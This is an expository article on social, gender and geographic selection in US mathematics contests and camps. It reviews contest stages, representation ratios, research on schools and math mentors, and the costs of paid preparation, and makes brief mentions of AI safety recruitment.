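# Social, gender and national selection in mathematics olympiads and in AI safety recruitment

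## How mathematics contests, camps and scholarships select students

Mathematics olympiads are contests in which school students work on problems well beyond the ordinary curriculum. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held yearly for secondary school students since 1959. Some universities and scholarship funds recruit olympiad contestants, and so do some programmes that introduce young people to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

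Students who reach the higher levels of mathematics contests are not representative of their generation. Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, studied 620 strong students nominated by olympiad organizations in 44 countries. Girls made up 23 percent of them, and 76 percent had at least one parent with a university degree. Figures like these have several possible causes, and nobody can determine them from a list of medallists.

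At the IMO itself the rules are simple. A country may send up to six students, who work alone on three problems on each of two days. The problems come from algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting). Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42, and medals go to individuals according to their totals. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 666 contestants on 117 teams, a record on both counts according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). (The MAA is the Mathematical Association of America, which picks the American team.)

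Recruiters value olympiad results because few teenagers have them and those few go on to win a disproportionate share of scientific honours. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) found that medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and the sciences, about 1,000 students a year, win 10 percent of the most prestigious science prizes, at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Three in 100 IMO gold medallists win such a prize, 60 times the rate for MIT alumni. A 2024 draft of the paper put the medallists' share of prizes at 5 percent and the gold medallists' rate at about one in 50 (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024). Agarwal and Gaule also have a stake in the finding, since they co-founded the Global Talent Fund. The fund's Backing Invisible Geniuses programme, described in the IMF's *The Talent Equation* (2025), offers scholarships and mentoring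 to young people of high ability. The prize rate among medallists also doesn't show how often equally able students who never entered a contest win these prizes.

### The American sequence

Most countries choose their IMO team through what Agarwal and Gaule call a pyramidal structure. Many students take a local or regional test, fewer go on to a national contest, and a handful reach the IMO.

In the United States, selection starts with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The AMC 10, for students in grade 10 and below, and the AMC 12, for students up to grade 12, each have 25 multiple-choice questions and last 75 minutes. The AMC 8, an easier test for younger students, does not qualify them for later rounds. According to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, over 300,000 students across more than 30 countries take at least one of the three tests each year.

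Students and parents cannot register for any of these tests themselves. An adult at a school, college, mathematics club or learning centre has to sign up as host, pay the fees and supervise. For the 2026 AMC 8, the MAA charged hosts $75 at the regular deadline, plus $25 for every ten students. These fees are small, but students still depend on an adult who knows that the contest exists and volunteers to run it.

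Everything after the AMC is by invitation. Through the 2025–26 season the MAA invited at least the top 2.5 percent of AMC 10 scorers and the top 5 percent of AMC 12 scorers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes guessing nearly worthless. The MAA then ranked students by an index:

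AMC score + 20 × AIME score

A correct AMC answer is worth 6 points, so one more correct AIME answer counted for more than three more correct AMC answers. Students at the top of the AMC 12 ranking went on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and those at the top of the AMC 10 ranking to its junior version, the USAJMO. Each olympiad has six problems that require written proofs, with nine hours to solve them over two days. In 2026 the MAA invited about 600 students to the two olympiads, roughly the top 11 percent of AIME participants, according to its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026). This implies that about 5,500 students took the AIME.

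Students can qualify in two other ways. A few get into the AIME or the olympiads through a problem-solving competition run by Art of Problem Solving, a company that sells contest courses. The MAA also invites the top-scoring girls on the AMC to the olympiads.

The best olympiad scorers spend part of the summer at a training camp, the Mathematical Olympiad Program. Under the rules from around the 2024–25 school year, as described in the guide *Team selection*, everyone at the camp sits a nine-problem test. Roughly the top 24, excluding those who have just finished school, stay in the running for the next year's IMO. They take more tests from December to March and then the USAMO again, and the six students with the highest weighted total form the team. A student has to get through most of the contests twice, once to reach the camp and again the year after, because the organizers expect candidates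 to requalify for the USAMO through the AMC and AIME. A student who discovers contest mathematics in the last year of school is normally too late.

The rules are changing for 2027. Cheng (2026), in *What is the AIME?*, a guide from a test-preparation company, reports that fixed scores (100 out of 150 on the AMC 10, 85 on the AMC 12) have replaced the percentages. Students will take the AIME at commercial testing centres, for a fee of $85, and must be at least 13. AMC scores will no longer count towards olympiad invitations. Until now, most students sat the AIME where they had sat the AMC. Students will depend less on a host for the AIME, but their families will have to book a place, pay for it and get to the centre. The MAA offers help with the fee, and with travel for students who live far away.

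### Selection stages

A selection stage is any step at which students drop out or organizers cut them. For a contest that leads to a camp, six stages matter: hearing of the contest, entering it, preparing for it, scoring above the cutoff, receiving an invitation, and accepting it. Only the scoring stage is a mathematics test. Entering depends on having a host. Invitations can depend on age or on where a student goes to school. Accepting can depend on distance. Agarwal and Gaule's study includes a 16-year-old from Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, who would have had to spend two to three days on a ferry to reach the national training in Manila.

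Modest gaps in pass rates multiply from stage to stage. In the invented example below, two groups start with 100,000 students each, and group B's pass rate at every stage is four fifths of group A's.

| Stage | A: pass rate | A: students left | B: pass rate | B: students left | B's share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the contest | 50% | 50,000 | 40% | 40,000 | 44% |
| Enter | 40% | 20,000 | 32% | 12,800 | 39% |
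| Prepare | 50% | 10,000 | 40% | 5,120 | 34% |
| Score above the cutoff | 10% | 1,000 | 8% | 410 | 29% |
| Receive an invitation | 50% | 500 | 40% | 164 | 25% |
| Accept | 80% | 400 | 64% | 105 | 21% |

At the end, group A outnumbers group B by almost four to one, because group B's pass rate is 0.8 times group A's at each of the six stages, and 0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26. An observer at the scoring stage would have seen pass rates of 10 and 8 percent and probably thought little of the difference. Closing the gap completely at any single stage would raise group B's final number by only a quarter, from 105 to 131, against 400 for group A.

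In practice, the stages affect one another (a student who expects to fail may not enter), and the gaps need not all run in the same direction. Some countries have also nearly eliminated the early stages. Agarwal and colleagues point out that about 18 million students in Brazil take part in OBMEP, the national olympiad created for public schools, while elsewhere the entrants may be a small group of enthusiasts.

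Scholarships and camps that recruit from contest results add another round of the same steps, because a medallist still has to hear of the offer, apply, win a place and be able to take it up. The pool they recruit from already has any imbalance that the contest produced.

### The representation ratio

The representation ratio measures such an imbalance as a group's share of those selected divided by its share of the population they came from. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 2 means the group's share of those selected is twice its share of the population. Group B in the table makes up 21 percent of those who accept and 50 percent of the students at the start, so its ratio is 0.42.

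For a real case, take the American training camp. MAA's *2025 Mathematical Olympiad Program Participants* (2025) lists the 63 students who agreed to have their names published. Twenty-one of them, exactly a third, attended schools in California, which has about 12 percent of the country's people:

33.3 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.8

New Hampshire has a much higher ratio, roughly 12, with three students on the list (4.8 percent) and about 0.4 percent of the population. But all three attended the same boarding school, Phillips Exeter Academy, and the MAA listed one of them under Illinois and another under New Jersey when it announced its international teams for 2026. The ratio reflects where the school is, which is not necessarily where the student grew up. The same problem affects California's ratio, but less. Two of its 21 students were enrolled at an online high school, and the MAA's team announcement listed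 both under Texas. Without them, California's ratio falls to 2.5.

These ratios are also unstable when counts are small. One student more or fewer changes New Hampshire's ratio by about four. The ratios depend heavily on the comparison population. Group B's ratio in the table is 0.42 when the comparison is with all students and 0.71 when it is with only those who had already scored above the cutoff. Both are correct, but the first covers the whole selection process and the second covers only what happened after the test.

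### Ability, preparation and entry

A low ratio is not enough to identify its cause. There are broadly three possible causes, and all of them can operate at once.

One is unequal ability at the time of testing, meaning that fewer students in one group can solve the problems. A score measures this ability fairly directly, but it cannot show whether the ability comes from a quick mind or from four years of coaching.

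Unequal preparation can produce real differences in ability by the time students are tested, so explanations based on preparation and ability overlap. If two students show the same promise at twelve but one receives far better teaching, that student will be more able by sixteen. Preparation matters more for mathematics contests than for most school subjects because, as Agarwal and Gaule explain, ordinary curricula rarely cover contest material. Most students depend on mathematics clubs, private tutors, online material or training camps, and in a few countries on specialized schools.

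Entry is also unequal, as some students who would have scored well never sit the test. They may have had no adult nearby to host it, or may not have thought it was meant for people like them. Agarwal and Gaule observe that contestants select themselves for interest in mathematics and for the confidence to attempt problems far outside the syllabus.

Free coaching does little for a student whose school offers no test, and students who have never seen a proof need more than a test in every school.

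To measure unequal entry, a researcher needs marks from an exam that everybody takes, linked to the contest's list of entrants. If girls and boys with the same marks enter at different rates, entry explains part of the gender gap in selection, and how much it explains depends on whether the students who didn't enter would have cleared the cutoff. Average scores among entrants can't replace this data and can be misleading. If only the keenest members of a group enter, the group may have the higher average and still lose many students who would have qualified.

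Measuring the effect of preparation requires records that follow students over time, including an early score and the training each one received. Even with such records, the effect is hard to isolate, because students who get coaching tend to be those who wanted it or whose parents sought it out, and they might have improved anyway. Any remaining gap between students with equal entry and equal training is the best available estimate of a difference in ability from other sources, but it also includes the effects of unrecorded factors, such as encouragement at home or nerves on the day.

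### Measuring the effect of training

The cleanest way to avoid the coaching problem is to offer training at random. Agarwal and Gaule randomly gave half of their 620 students a free place on an 18-week online combinatorics course, and gave the other half the textbook and a study plan.

An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered a programme, whether or not people use it. Researchers estimate it by comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Agarwal and Gaule found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations on the final exam (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). An organizer deciding whether to offer free places needs this estimate, but it is a poor guide to how much the course helps students who follow it, since about half of those with a place did a week's work or less.

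Diligent students differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two groups would again mix the effect of the course with those differences. Agarwal and Gaule instead use the random offer of a place as an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes access to the course but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Students with a place were active for about one month on average, so a gain of 0.16 standard deviations from the offer is roughly 0.16 per month of activity. The whole course lasts a little over four months, which gives their estimate of 0.66 standard deviations for a student who stayed to the end.

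The larger figure, unlike the smaller one, depends on the assumptions that the fourth month of work is as useful as the first and that the offer raised scores only through work on the course. If some students took the offer as a sign of confidence in them and studied harder on their own, the larger figure includes gains that the course did not produce.

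## American schools and teachers behind top contest scorers

American students normally enter the AMC through a school, so who becomes a top scorer depends partly on the school. Ellison and Swanson (2015), in *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?*, compared high schools whose students come from similar backgrounds and found large differences in the number of top scorers. Calaway (2024), in *Early Mentors for Exceptional Students*, followed schools over time to see what changes when a teacher starts to run contests.

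### Differences between similar schools

Ellison and Swanson used the 2007 AMC 12, which about 100,000 students took at some 3,000 high schools. They counted the students at each school who scored at least 100 out of 150, which takes about 14 correct answers out of 25. They judge this roughly as hard as scoring a perfect 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance test. They also counted those who scored at least 120, which was well above the 99.9th percentile. These cutoffs do not apply to today's contest. In 2025 a student needed 150 points on one version of the AMC 12 and 145.5 on the other to be in the top 1 percent, according to *allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026), a report in the school newspaper El Estoque on claims that students share leaked papers.

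The sample consists of 1,984 ordinary public high schools that offered the AMC 12. Ellison and Swanson left out private, single-sex and charter schools, and magnet schools, which are public schools with special programmes that attract students from a wide area. When a school selects its students, its own effect on scores cannot be separated from the effect of that selection. But the excluded schools taught more than 40 percent of high scorers. The sample also leaves out the roughly 90 percent of American high schools that do not offer the test.

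Even this sample of 1,984 schools had only 1,596 high scorers, or 0.8 per school. If schools with the same kind of students all had the same chance of producing a high scorer, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. About 975 schools would then have had none, and practically no school would have had seven or more. In fact, 1,311 schools had none and 45 had seven or more.

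Ellison and Swanson therefore gave each school a multiplier of its own:

expected number of high scorers = e^(Xβ) × u

Here X is a list of the school's measured traits, such as its size and the education of adults in its ZIP code, and β is the list of weights that fit the data best. The multiplier u averages 1 across schools. A school with u = 2 produces high scorers at twice the rate of a typical school with the same traits. A single school's count is too small to estimate its u precisely, but 1,984 counts together are enough to estimate how widely u varies.

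Parental education has the strongest effect of the measured traits. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a graduate degree is associated with 7.0 percent more high scorers, and the same increase in the share whose highest degree is a bachelor's with 2.5 percent more. Because the traits enter the model as an exponent, their effects compound, and a ten-point increase in the share with graduate degrees roughly doubles the expected number of high scorers. A one-point increase in the share of Asian American students is associated with 1.8 percent more high scorers, and the same increase in the share of Hispanic students with 1.8 percent fewer.

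Income is a less consistent predictor. Each additional percentage point of students on free school lunches, a common measure of poverty, is associated with about 2.3 percent fewer high scorers. Yet when Ellison and Swanson hold the other traits fixed, areas have about 7 percent fewer high scorers for every 10 percent increase in median income. They suggest that the few schools in poor areas that offer the AMC may be very unusual, or that the relationship may not be linear. Calaway's data from 1994 to 2020 show the same pattern. Cities with more college graduates have many more top scorers, but among cities with the same level of education, those with higher incomes have fewer. The advantage of prosperous suburbs in these contests therefore appears to be tied to parents' education rather than their money.

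All of these traits describe schools and neighbourhoods, and a high scorer in a town with many professors may be the child of a bus driver. Nobody asked the high scorers about their own parents' income or education.

The multiplier u varies widely among schools. Its variance is 0.73 in the simplest version of the model, so a school one standard deviation above average produces high scorers at 1.85 times the rate expected for its traits. The variance is 0.96 in a more flexible version that does not impose a shape on the distribution. In that version, about 32 percent of schools produce high scorers at less than half the expected rate. The upper tail is thick, with 11 percent of schools at more than twice the expected rate and 1 percent, or about 20 schools, at more than five times.

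Vestavia Hills High School, near Birmingham, Alabama, is the most extreme case, with 19 high scorers compared with 1.6 predicted from its traits. Terre Haute South Vigo in Indiana had seven, compared with a predicted 0.5. Most of the 20 schools with the most surprising totals are ordinary comprehensive schools, and over half are in districts with no more than three high schools.

### Whether able families explain the difference

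The multiplier u reflects whatever the model's measured traits do not explain, and good teaching is only one possible part of that. Parents of gifted children may move to districts with a reputation for mathematics. Adults in a town may hold graduate degrees in engineering rather than law. Some schools may also push their best students to sit the AMC more than others do. Ellison and Swanson investigated how much of the variation such explanations could account for.

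They addressed uneven participation by looking at the 120-point level. They argue that a student who can score 120 has almost certainly practiced contest mathematics and is unlikely to skip the main contest. The evidence for this is decent. All 30 of the top finishers in a Georgia state contest had taken the AMC 12, as had 17 of the 20 winners in Massachusetts. If uneven participation explained the differences between schools, those differences should shrink at 120 points, but the variance of u tripled to 2.18.

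That addresses participation well but not sorting. A small difference in average ability between two groups produces a large ratio between their numbers of top scorers, whether the difference comes from teachers or from the families who moved in.

The main test for sorting uses perfect mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, a rival entrance test. A school with unusually able students should have an excess of perfect scores as well as an excess of AMC high scorers. Ellison and Swanson fitted the same model to perfect scores and found a variance of 0.23, compared with 0.73 for the AMC. Just 2 percent of schools produced perfect scores at more than twice the expected rate, and 0.02 percent at more than five times, so the thick tail was almost absent. They conclude from the ratio of the two variances that unmeasured differences between families explain at most 32 percent of the variance in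 the AMC results. They consider this bound conservative because some schools surely prepare students better for the SAT too.

The bound assumes that families sort among schools in the same way for both tests, which may not be true. A family whose child already loves contests may choose Vestavia Hills for its mathematics team, which would raise the school's AMC count but barely affect its SAT results. Paid courses outside school could have the same effect where they are popular. The SAT also distinguishes poorly among students at this level. Ellison and Swanson report that only 15 percent of students who retake it after a perfect score get one again, and that these retakers average 752. Perfect scorers are therefore a fairly broad group, and exceptional students could be much more concentrated in particular schools than perfect scorers are.

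Ellison and Swanson also tested whether the successful schools simply teach mathematics well to all their students. Adding each school's average SAT or ACT score to the model reduced the variance of u only from 0.73 to 0.57, so most of the difference between schools is specific to their strongest students. A comparison based on girls alone was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Friends who spur each other on could produce clusters of top scorers without any help from teachers. Ellison and Swanson prove that, in a single year of data, this model and one based on school quality give identical distributions of counts. To separate them, they added 2003 results for 1,606 of the schools. Hardly any student was in high school in both 2003 and 2007, so a group of friends in 2003 should have had little effect on the 2007 count, while a lasting feature of the school would raise both counts. They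 estimated a variance of 0.56 for the lasting part and 0.12 for the part from friends within a cohort. The lasting feature may be a teacher or a club tradition, but it may equally be the neighbourhood, so the comparison cannot rule out sorting.

Studies of selective public schools in Boston and New York, which Ellison and Swanson discuss, give some reason for caution because they found no gain in test scores for students who barely got in. Ellison and Swanson reply that the strongest students may benefit even if borderline ones do not, and that the AMC measures deeper understanding than the tests in those studies. Both replies are plausible, but no direct evidence supports either. On balance, the SAT comparison makes it hard to believe that sorting explains everything, and the 32 percent bound is probably too low.

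Ellison and Swanson compared the 20 schools whose success was most surprising with 20 that had similar predictions and ordinary results. They found a "star" mathematics teacher at eight of the surprising schools and at none of the others. At Lincoln East in Nebraska, Leona Penner taught the top students from grade 7 through grade 10, with extra number theory, logic and proof. The successful schools also tended to split geometry and algebra into three levels rather than two, and Vestavia Hills offered an additional mathematics class before school and at lunch. Ellison and Swanson present this as informal evidence, and some of it comes from newspaper profiles, which tend to be about teachers whose students have already won.

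### When a teacher starts to run contests

Calaway's study can better isolate the teacher's effect because it compares the same schools before and after a teacher becomes active. He began with the AMC's honour rolls from 1980 to 2020, which name the top scorers and their schools. The older ones existed only as printed booklets, so he wrote to thousands of current and former teachers to find copies. The honour rolls have a serious gap, since they don't record who organized the test at a school or which schools took part without producing a top scorer.

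Calaway filled the gap with the records of Math League, a separate contest organization. Its files for 1994 to 2020 list every participating school and the person in charge there. He calls these people math mentors, meaning teachers who organize contests or a mathematics club at a school.

He then studied the public schools that got their first Math League mentor between 1994 and 2020, about 1,290 middle schools and 1,226 high schools. For each year he counted the students who ranked in the national top 3,200 on the AMC 8 or the AMC 12. The difference-in-differences method compares the change at a school when its mentor starts with the change over the same years at schools without an active mentor. The difference between the two is the mentor's effect, provided that both groups of schools would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

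After a mentor became active, the number of top scorers rose by 248 percent at middle schools and by 110 percent at high schools. The number had been flat in the years before. It climbed steeply for about two years and then stayed at the new level. When Calaway assigned made-up mentor start dates to schools that never joined Math League, he found no effect. The abstract of a later version reports that the number of top scorers falls by a comparable amount when a mentor leaves.

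The percentages are large because the starting numbers are tiny. In a linear version of the model, a mentor adds 0.215 top scorers a year at a middle school and 0.108 at a high school. That is one extra student about every five years at a middle school and every nine at a high school.

The headline percentages also come from a model that compares schools with one another as well as with their own past. When Calaway compares each school only with its own past, the effects fall to 165 percent for middle schools and 47 percent for high schools. He prefers the larger estimates because the stricter model drops every school that never had a top scorer. Those schools make up more than 60 percent of the sample, and a mentor might matter most in them. But they also include schools where a mentor arrived and still nobody made the list, so 47 percent is the safer number for high schools.

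### Discovery or training

Calaway attributes these effects mainly to mentors finding students who were already exceptional and giving them the chance to show it. He bases this partly on the size of the increase. Very few students could reach the national top 3,200, however good their coaching, so a teacher who more than doubles their school's number within a couple of years has probably found some who were already close.

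Calaway also tried to separate mentors' effect on participation in the AMC from their effect on results. A school can have no top scorers because it never gave the test or because it gave the test and nobody made the list, so he used a model that estimates how likely each explanation is for a given school and year. Mentors cut the odds that a school stays out of the AMC by 72 percent at middle schools and 58 percent at high schools. Among schools that took part, mentors raised the number of top scorers by 52 percent at high schools and 18 percent at middle schools, though the middle school effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

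So at middle schools, almost the whole effect comes from giving the test. One mathematician who now advises leaders of mathematics clubs told the MAA about never having the chance to take the AMC at school and not knowing that it existed. At high schools, something else also contributes, and the 52 percent could come from coaching or from a teacher persuading a quiet student to sign up for a test that the school already offered.

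Calaway doesn't know which schools gave the AMC, so his split between participation and results depends on an assumption about how the zeros are distributed, and a different assumption could change that split. The two-year climb also fits training quite well, since two years is long enough to learn a good deal of contest mathematics.

A gifted student may also be the reason a mentor starts. Suppose a brilliant sixth-grader enrols and her parents ask the school to start a contest club. Counts would be flat beforehand and jump when the club starts, as they do in the data. The club might then fold when she leaves, which would explain why counts fall when a mentor stops. In Calaway's Wisconsin records, mentors ran Math League for 3.5 years on average, about as long as a student spends at a high school. But counts stay high for as long as a mentor remains active, and one gifted child cannot explain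 that at schools where the mentor stays for a decade.

Mentors make more difference at schools with poorer students. Calaway's within-school estimates imply that a mentor raises the number of top scorers by about 28 percent at a high school with no students on free lunches, and by about 62 percent where a fifth of students receive them. He attributes this to better-off schools being more likely to run the AMC already. If so, mentors partly substitute for advantages that other schools already have. But schools that never joined Math League have more students on free lunches than schools that joined early (33 percent against 22 percent at high school level), so poorer schools, where mentors would help more, are less likely to have them.

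Most of these mentors have ordinary backgrounds. In Wisconsin, where Calaway could match 257 of them to staff records, 84 percent were mathematics teachers, with 12 years of experience on average. Only 14 percent appeared in the records as club advisors, which suggests that most got no pay or recognition for the work. Of 1,972 mentors with LinkedIn profiles, 4 percent listed a selective university, though about half listed no university. Very few had been top AMC scorers themselves.

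This is compatible with the star teachers in Ellison and Swanson's study, which looked at the most extreme schools in the country, where somebody like Penner had built a curriculum over decades. Calaway measured the difference between having no organizer and having an average one. An ordinary teacher willing to order the papers and book a room can apparently fill that role. Math League charges a school about $100 and the AMC about $184, by Calaway's figures.

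### Later education and careers

Calaway also asked whether a mentor changes what happens to students whose talent is already known. He found the LinkedIn profiles of 8,719 people who had been top scorers on the AMC 8 at ordinary public middle schools, and compared those who had a Math League mentor in high school with those who did not. Math League does not list every participant, so he counted students as having a mentor if they got a perfect score on at least one of its high school tests. There are six tests a year, and he reasons that students this strong would get at least one perfect score if they took part. By this measure, 1,527 had a mentor.

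An ordinary regression comparing students from the same school district with the same AMC 8 rank and similar backgrounds estimates that a mentor raises the chance of attending a selective university by 5.7 percentage points, against an average rate of 21 percent. As with coaching, the students who enter a mentor's contests may simply be keener.

Calaway's instrumental variable is meant to remove this problem. It records whether a student's middle school was within five miles of a high school in the same district that had an active mentor while the student was of high school age. Students do not choose this in the way they choose to join a club, so a difference in outcomes between students near a mentor and other students in the district should reflect the mentor. Students near one were 9.1 points more likely to count as having a mentor. Calaway's results imply that they were also about 3.7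 points more likely to attend a selective university. If the nearby mentor is the only reason for that difference, the effect of actually having one is

3.7 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 41 percentage points

The table gives both kinds of estimate in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals calculated from Calaway's standard errors. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Outcome | Average rate | Ordinary regression | Instrumental estimate | 95% interval for the instrumental estimate |
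|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective university | 21% | 5.7 | 41 | 3 to 79 |
| STEM degree subject | 51% | 3.8 | 47 | 0 to 94 |
| PhD | 8% | 2.2 | 23 | −3 to 48 |
| Research career | 9% | 1.7 | 25 | −3 to 53 |

The intervals are so wide because the instrument affects few students. Dividing by 0.091 multiplies both the 3.7 points and their uncertainty by eleven. The data are therefore compatible with effects on university attendance ranging from slightly below the ordinary regression estimate to implausibly large for any school programme.

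Any error caused by a flaw in the instrument is multiplied by the same factor. Comparing students within a district removes differences in district funding, but two high schools in one district can still differ. If the one with Math League also has a better college counsellor, and this alone raises attendance by one point, the instrumental estimate rises by eleven points. The definition of a mentor could also inflate the estimate. Calaway's figures imply that only about 23 percent of the students who had a mentor nearby count as having one. If some of the others joined the club, benefited from it and never got a perfect score, the 3.7 points include their gains, but they aren't counted in the 9.1.

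Calaway offers a different reason for the gap between 5.7 and 41 points. An instrumental estimate applies only to students whose behaviour the instrument changes, here those who take part only if a mentor is nearby. He argues that these students gain most because they have the fewest alternatives, while more privileged students find a club or a coach elsewhere. This is reasonable, but for a mentor to add 41 points, at least 41 percent of these students would have to attend a selective university once they had one, and the rate among all students with a mentor was 29 percent. It would be odd if those with the fewest advantages did so much better than the rest. The effect is probably positive and may well exceed 5.7 points for some students, but the 41-point estimate is not reliable enough to use for planning.

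The abstract of the later version gives no numbers for these outcomes. It lists attending a highly selective university, getting a patent and working at an elite technology firm as outcomes that a mentor makes more likely, and it no longer mentions PhDs.

### Students whom the contest never identified

About 8,160 ordinary public high schools never had a Math League mentor between 1994 and 2020. They produced 9,092 top scorers on the AMC 12 in that period. Calaway's model predicts that they would have produced 20,360 if every one of them had had a mentor throughout. He calls the difference "missing" students, and it comes to about 11,200, or 55 percent of the predicted total.

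The missing students live disproportionately in states with large rural populations. Calaway estimates that many states, especially in the Rocky Mountains and the central South, had five missing students for every one the AMC identified. Ellison and Swanson's sample leaves these students out because it contains only schools that offer the test.

The model predicts reasonably well how many top scorers these schools produced without mentors. After Calaway removed Hawaii, its predictions were 7 percent too high on average. It had predicted about as many top scorers from Hawaii's 34 schools as from California's 734. The model relies heavily on the share of Asian students, and Hawaii's schools are unlike any in the data he fitted it to.

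A harder problem is that Calaway's "missing" students include some at schools that already take part in the AMC, though he describes them as unidentified simply because their schools did not. His prediction includes the 52 percent by which mentors raise results at participating high schools, which alone would lift 9,092 to about 13,800. So about two fifths of the missing students are people a mentor would have had to recruit at a school already giving the test, or train up to the standard. Offering the AMC everywhere without mentors would find fewer than 11,200.

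The count also depends on a ranking. The 11,200 are students who would have met the standard of the time, but the list has only 3,200 places a year. If thousands of new schools entered strong candidates, the cutoff would rise and others would drop off the list. For a recruiter who takes a fixed number of students from the top of such a list, wider entry would change which students are chosen and raise the standard.

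Calaway thinks it unlikely that 8,160 schools could all find a teacher as effective as the existing mentors. An organizer who had such teachers would still need to place them in about 20 randomly chosen schools to find one missing student a year. He suggests starting with schools where the model predicts many top scorers but the AMC has found few.

### Unequal paths after equal scores

Calaway matched 24,434 high scorers on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 to LinkedIn profiles and found that 31 percent had attended a selective university, compared with 2 percent of other graduates of the same sex and year. Among students from the same high school with similar AMC ranks, girls were 5.7 percentage points less likely than boys to attend a selective university and 20 points less likely to study a STEM subject. Among top scorers on the AMC 8, the gaps were 4 and 19 points.

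Calaway also found that boys with better AMC ranks were more likely to attend a selective university, while a better rank made no visible difference for girls. He acknowledges that girls may prefer other subjects, but preferring history or medicine would not keep anyone out of a selective university. The data do not include applications or offers, so it is unclear whether high-ranking girls who did not attend were turned down or never applied.

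Asian American students were 4.6 percentage points more likely than white students with the same rank and school to attend a selective university. In the high school sample, the two groups did not differ in their choice of STEM subjects, and Asian American students were 3 percentage points less likely to earn a PhD. The database company that supplied the profiles inferred gender and ethnicity from names and locations, which makes all of these comparisons somewhat less accurate.

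Among top scorers with the same rank, those from cities with few college graduates were much less likely to attend a selective university. They were no less likely to study a STEM subject, earn a PhD or go into research, so they apparently lacked access to particular universities, not interest in science. A scholarship fund or fellowship that recruits mainly on selective campuses would miss some of these students, even though they had already scored at the top of the AMC.

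## Paid preparation and summer mathematics camps in the United States

A math mentor can enter students in the AMC cheaply, but training for the later rounds costs far more. Families buy much of this training outside school, through courses, private coaching and residential summer camps.

### Courses and coaching

The best-known seller is Art of Problem Solving (AoPS). Its online school has trained several IMO gold medallists, according to the Art of Problem Solving Initiative, a charity the company supports. In AoPS's *Class Schedule* for spring 2025, a 12-week online course in AMC 10, AMC 12 or AIME problems cost $400, or about $22 an hour. Most single-subject courses, such as number theory or calculus, cost between $400 and $810. MathWOOT, a seven-month programme for students preparing for national olympiads, cost $895.

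The company also runs AoPS Academy, which teaches weekly classes at local centres and online. A year of its online AMC training, at two hours a week, costs $2,110 without books. A year of in-person classes in Irvine, California, costs $2,627 including fees, based on the prices in AoPS Academy's *Irvine Tuition*.

Packages with private coaching cost more. Areteem's *2026-27 Gold AMC 10 Intensive Training* costs $3,680 and includes weekly classes, graded homework, eight mock exams and four hours of individual coaching. Some universities charge less. Stony Brook University's *AMC Prep Program* cost $250 for four Saturdays of AMC 10 and 12 preparation in fall 2025.

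Financial aid for courses is harder to find out about than aid for camps. In the homeschooling forum thread *FYI Pathway Scholarship Program at AoPS Academies*, a parent described a scholarship for families whose income would qualify them for free or reduced-price school lunches. The Irvine price list doesn't mention the scholarship.

### Camp fees and one family's bill

Canada/USA Mathcamp, PROMYS and the Ross Program are residential summer camps where teenagers study university-style mathematics. They attract many of the same students as mathematics contests, although they do not train students for contests in particular.

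Mathcamp charged up to $7,500 in 2026. Mathcamp's *Financial Aid* promises free tuition to American and Canadian families with incomes under $100,000 and typical assets, and those with incomes under $75,000 usually get their travel paid too. The average award covers half of tuition for incomes between $100,000 and $150,000, and a quarter for incomes up to $200,000. Mathcamp's admissions staff do not know who has asked for aid.

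PROMYS, a six-week camp for about 80 students at Boston University, charged up to $8,000 in 2026 but was free for American families with incomes under $80,000, according to its *Quick Facts for Students*. Ross, another six-week camp, charged $7,500. Students can ask for aid once admitted, according to Ross Program's *Application & Financial Aid*. The program hopes to give everyone enough to attend, but it sets no income below which the camp is free. A family that cannot pay $7,500 therefore has to apply without knowing what it would owe.

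The table shows costs for a hypothetical student who starts extra classes in grade 7 and attends Mathcamp after grades 10 and 11. Prices for the AoPS online school are from 2025, and those for AoPS Academy and Mathcamp are more recent. The amounts include books where AoPS sells them with the course, but exclude travel.

| Stage | What the family buys | No aid | Income $120,000 | Income $70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
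| Grade 7 | A year of prealgebra at AoPS Academy | $2,008 | $2,008 | $2,008 |
| Grade 8 | Two AoPS courses, in counting and number theory | $904 | $904 | $904 |
| Grade 9 | A year of AMC training at AoPS Academy | $2,159 | $2,159 | $2,159 |
| Grade 10 | One AMC 12 course and two AIME courses | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Summer | Mathcamp | $7,500 | $3,750 | $0 |
| Grade 11 | MathWOOT | $895 | $895 | $895 |
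| Summer | Mathcamp | $7,500 | $3,750 | $0 |
| Total | | $22,166 | $14,666 | $7,166 |

Camp aid cuts the poorest family's bill by two thirds. The remaining $7,166 is all for courses, and the family has to pay $6,271 of it before the first summer, with no guarantee that Mathcamp will admit their child. Free tuition, which some camps linked to AI safety also offer, does not help students who never got the preparation they needed to be admitted.

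A student can prepare for much less with the books for an AoPS course, which cost roughly $50 to $75. In Agarwal and Gaule's trial, the offer of a free AoPS course raised scores only modestly compared with a textbook and a study plan. But a student working alone needs to know which book to get, and usually learns this from an adult or a friend who has done contests. This may partly explain why parents' education predicted high AMC scores better than income did in Ellison and Swanson's data.

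### How the camps choose students

All three camps ask applicants to solve a set of hard problems. Mathcamp's set is called the Qualifying Quiz, and applicants had six weeks to work on it in 2026. Mathcamp says most of the students it admits have fully or partly solved at least half of the problems. The quiz requires proofs, and most Mathcamp students are already comfortable reading and writing them. Ordinary school courses give little practice with proofs, so a student who has had a coach mark a few dozen starts well ahead of one who has never written any.

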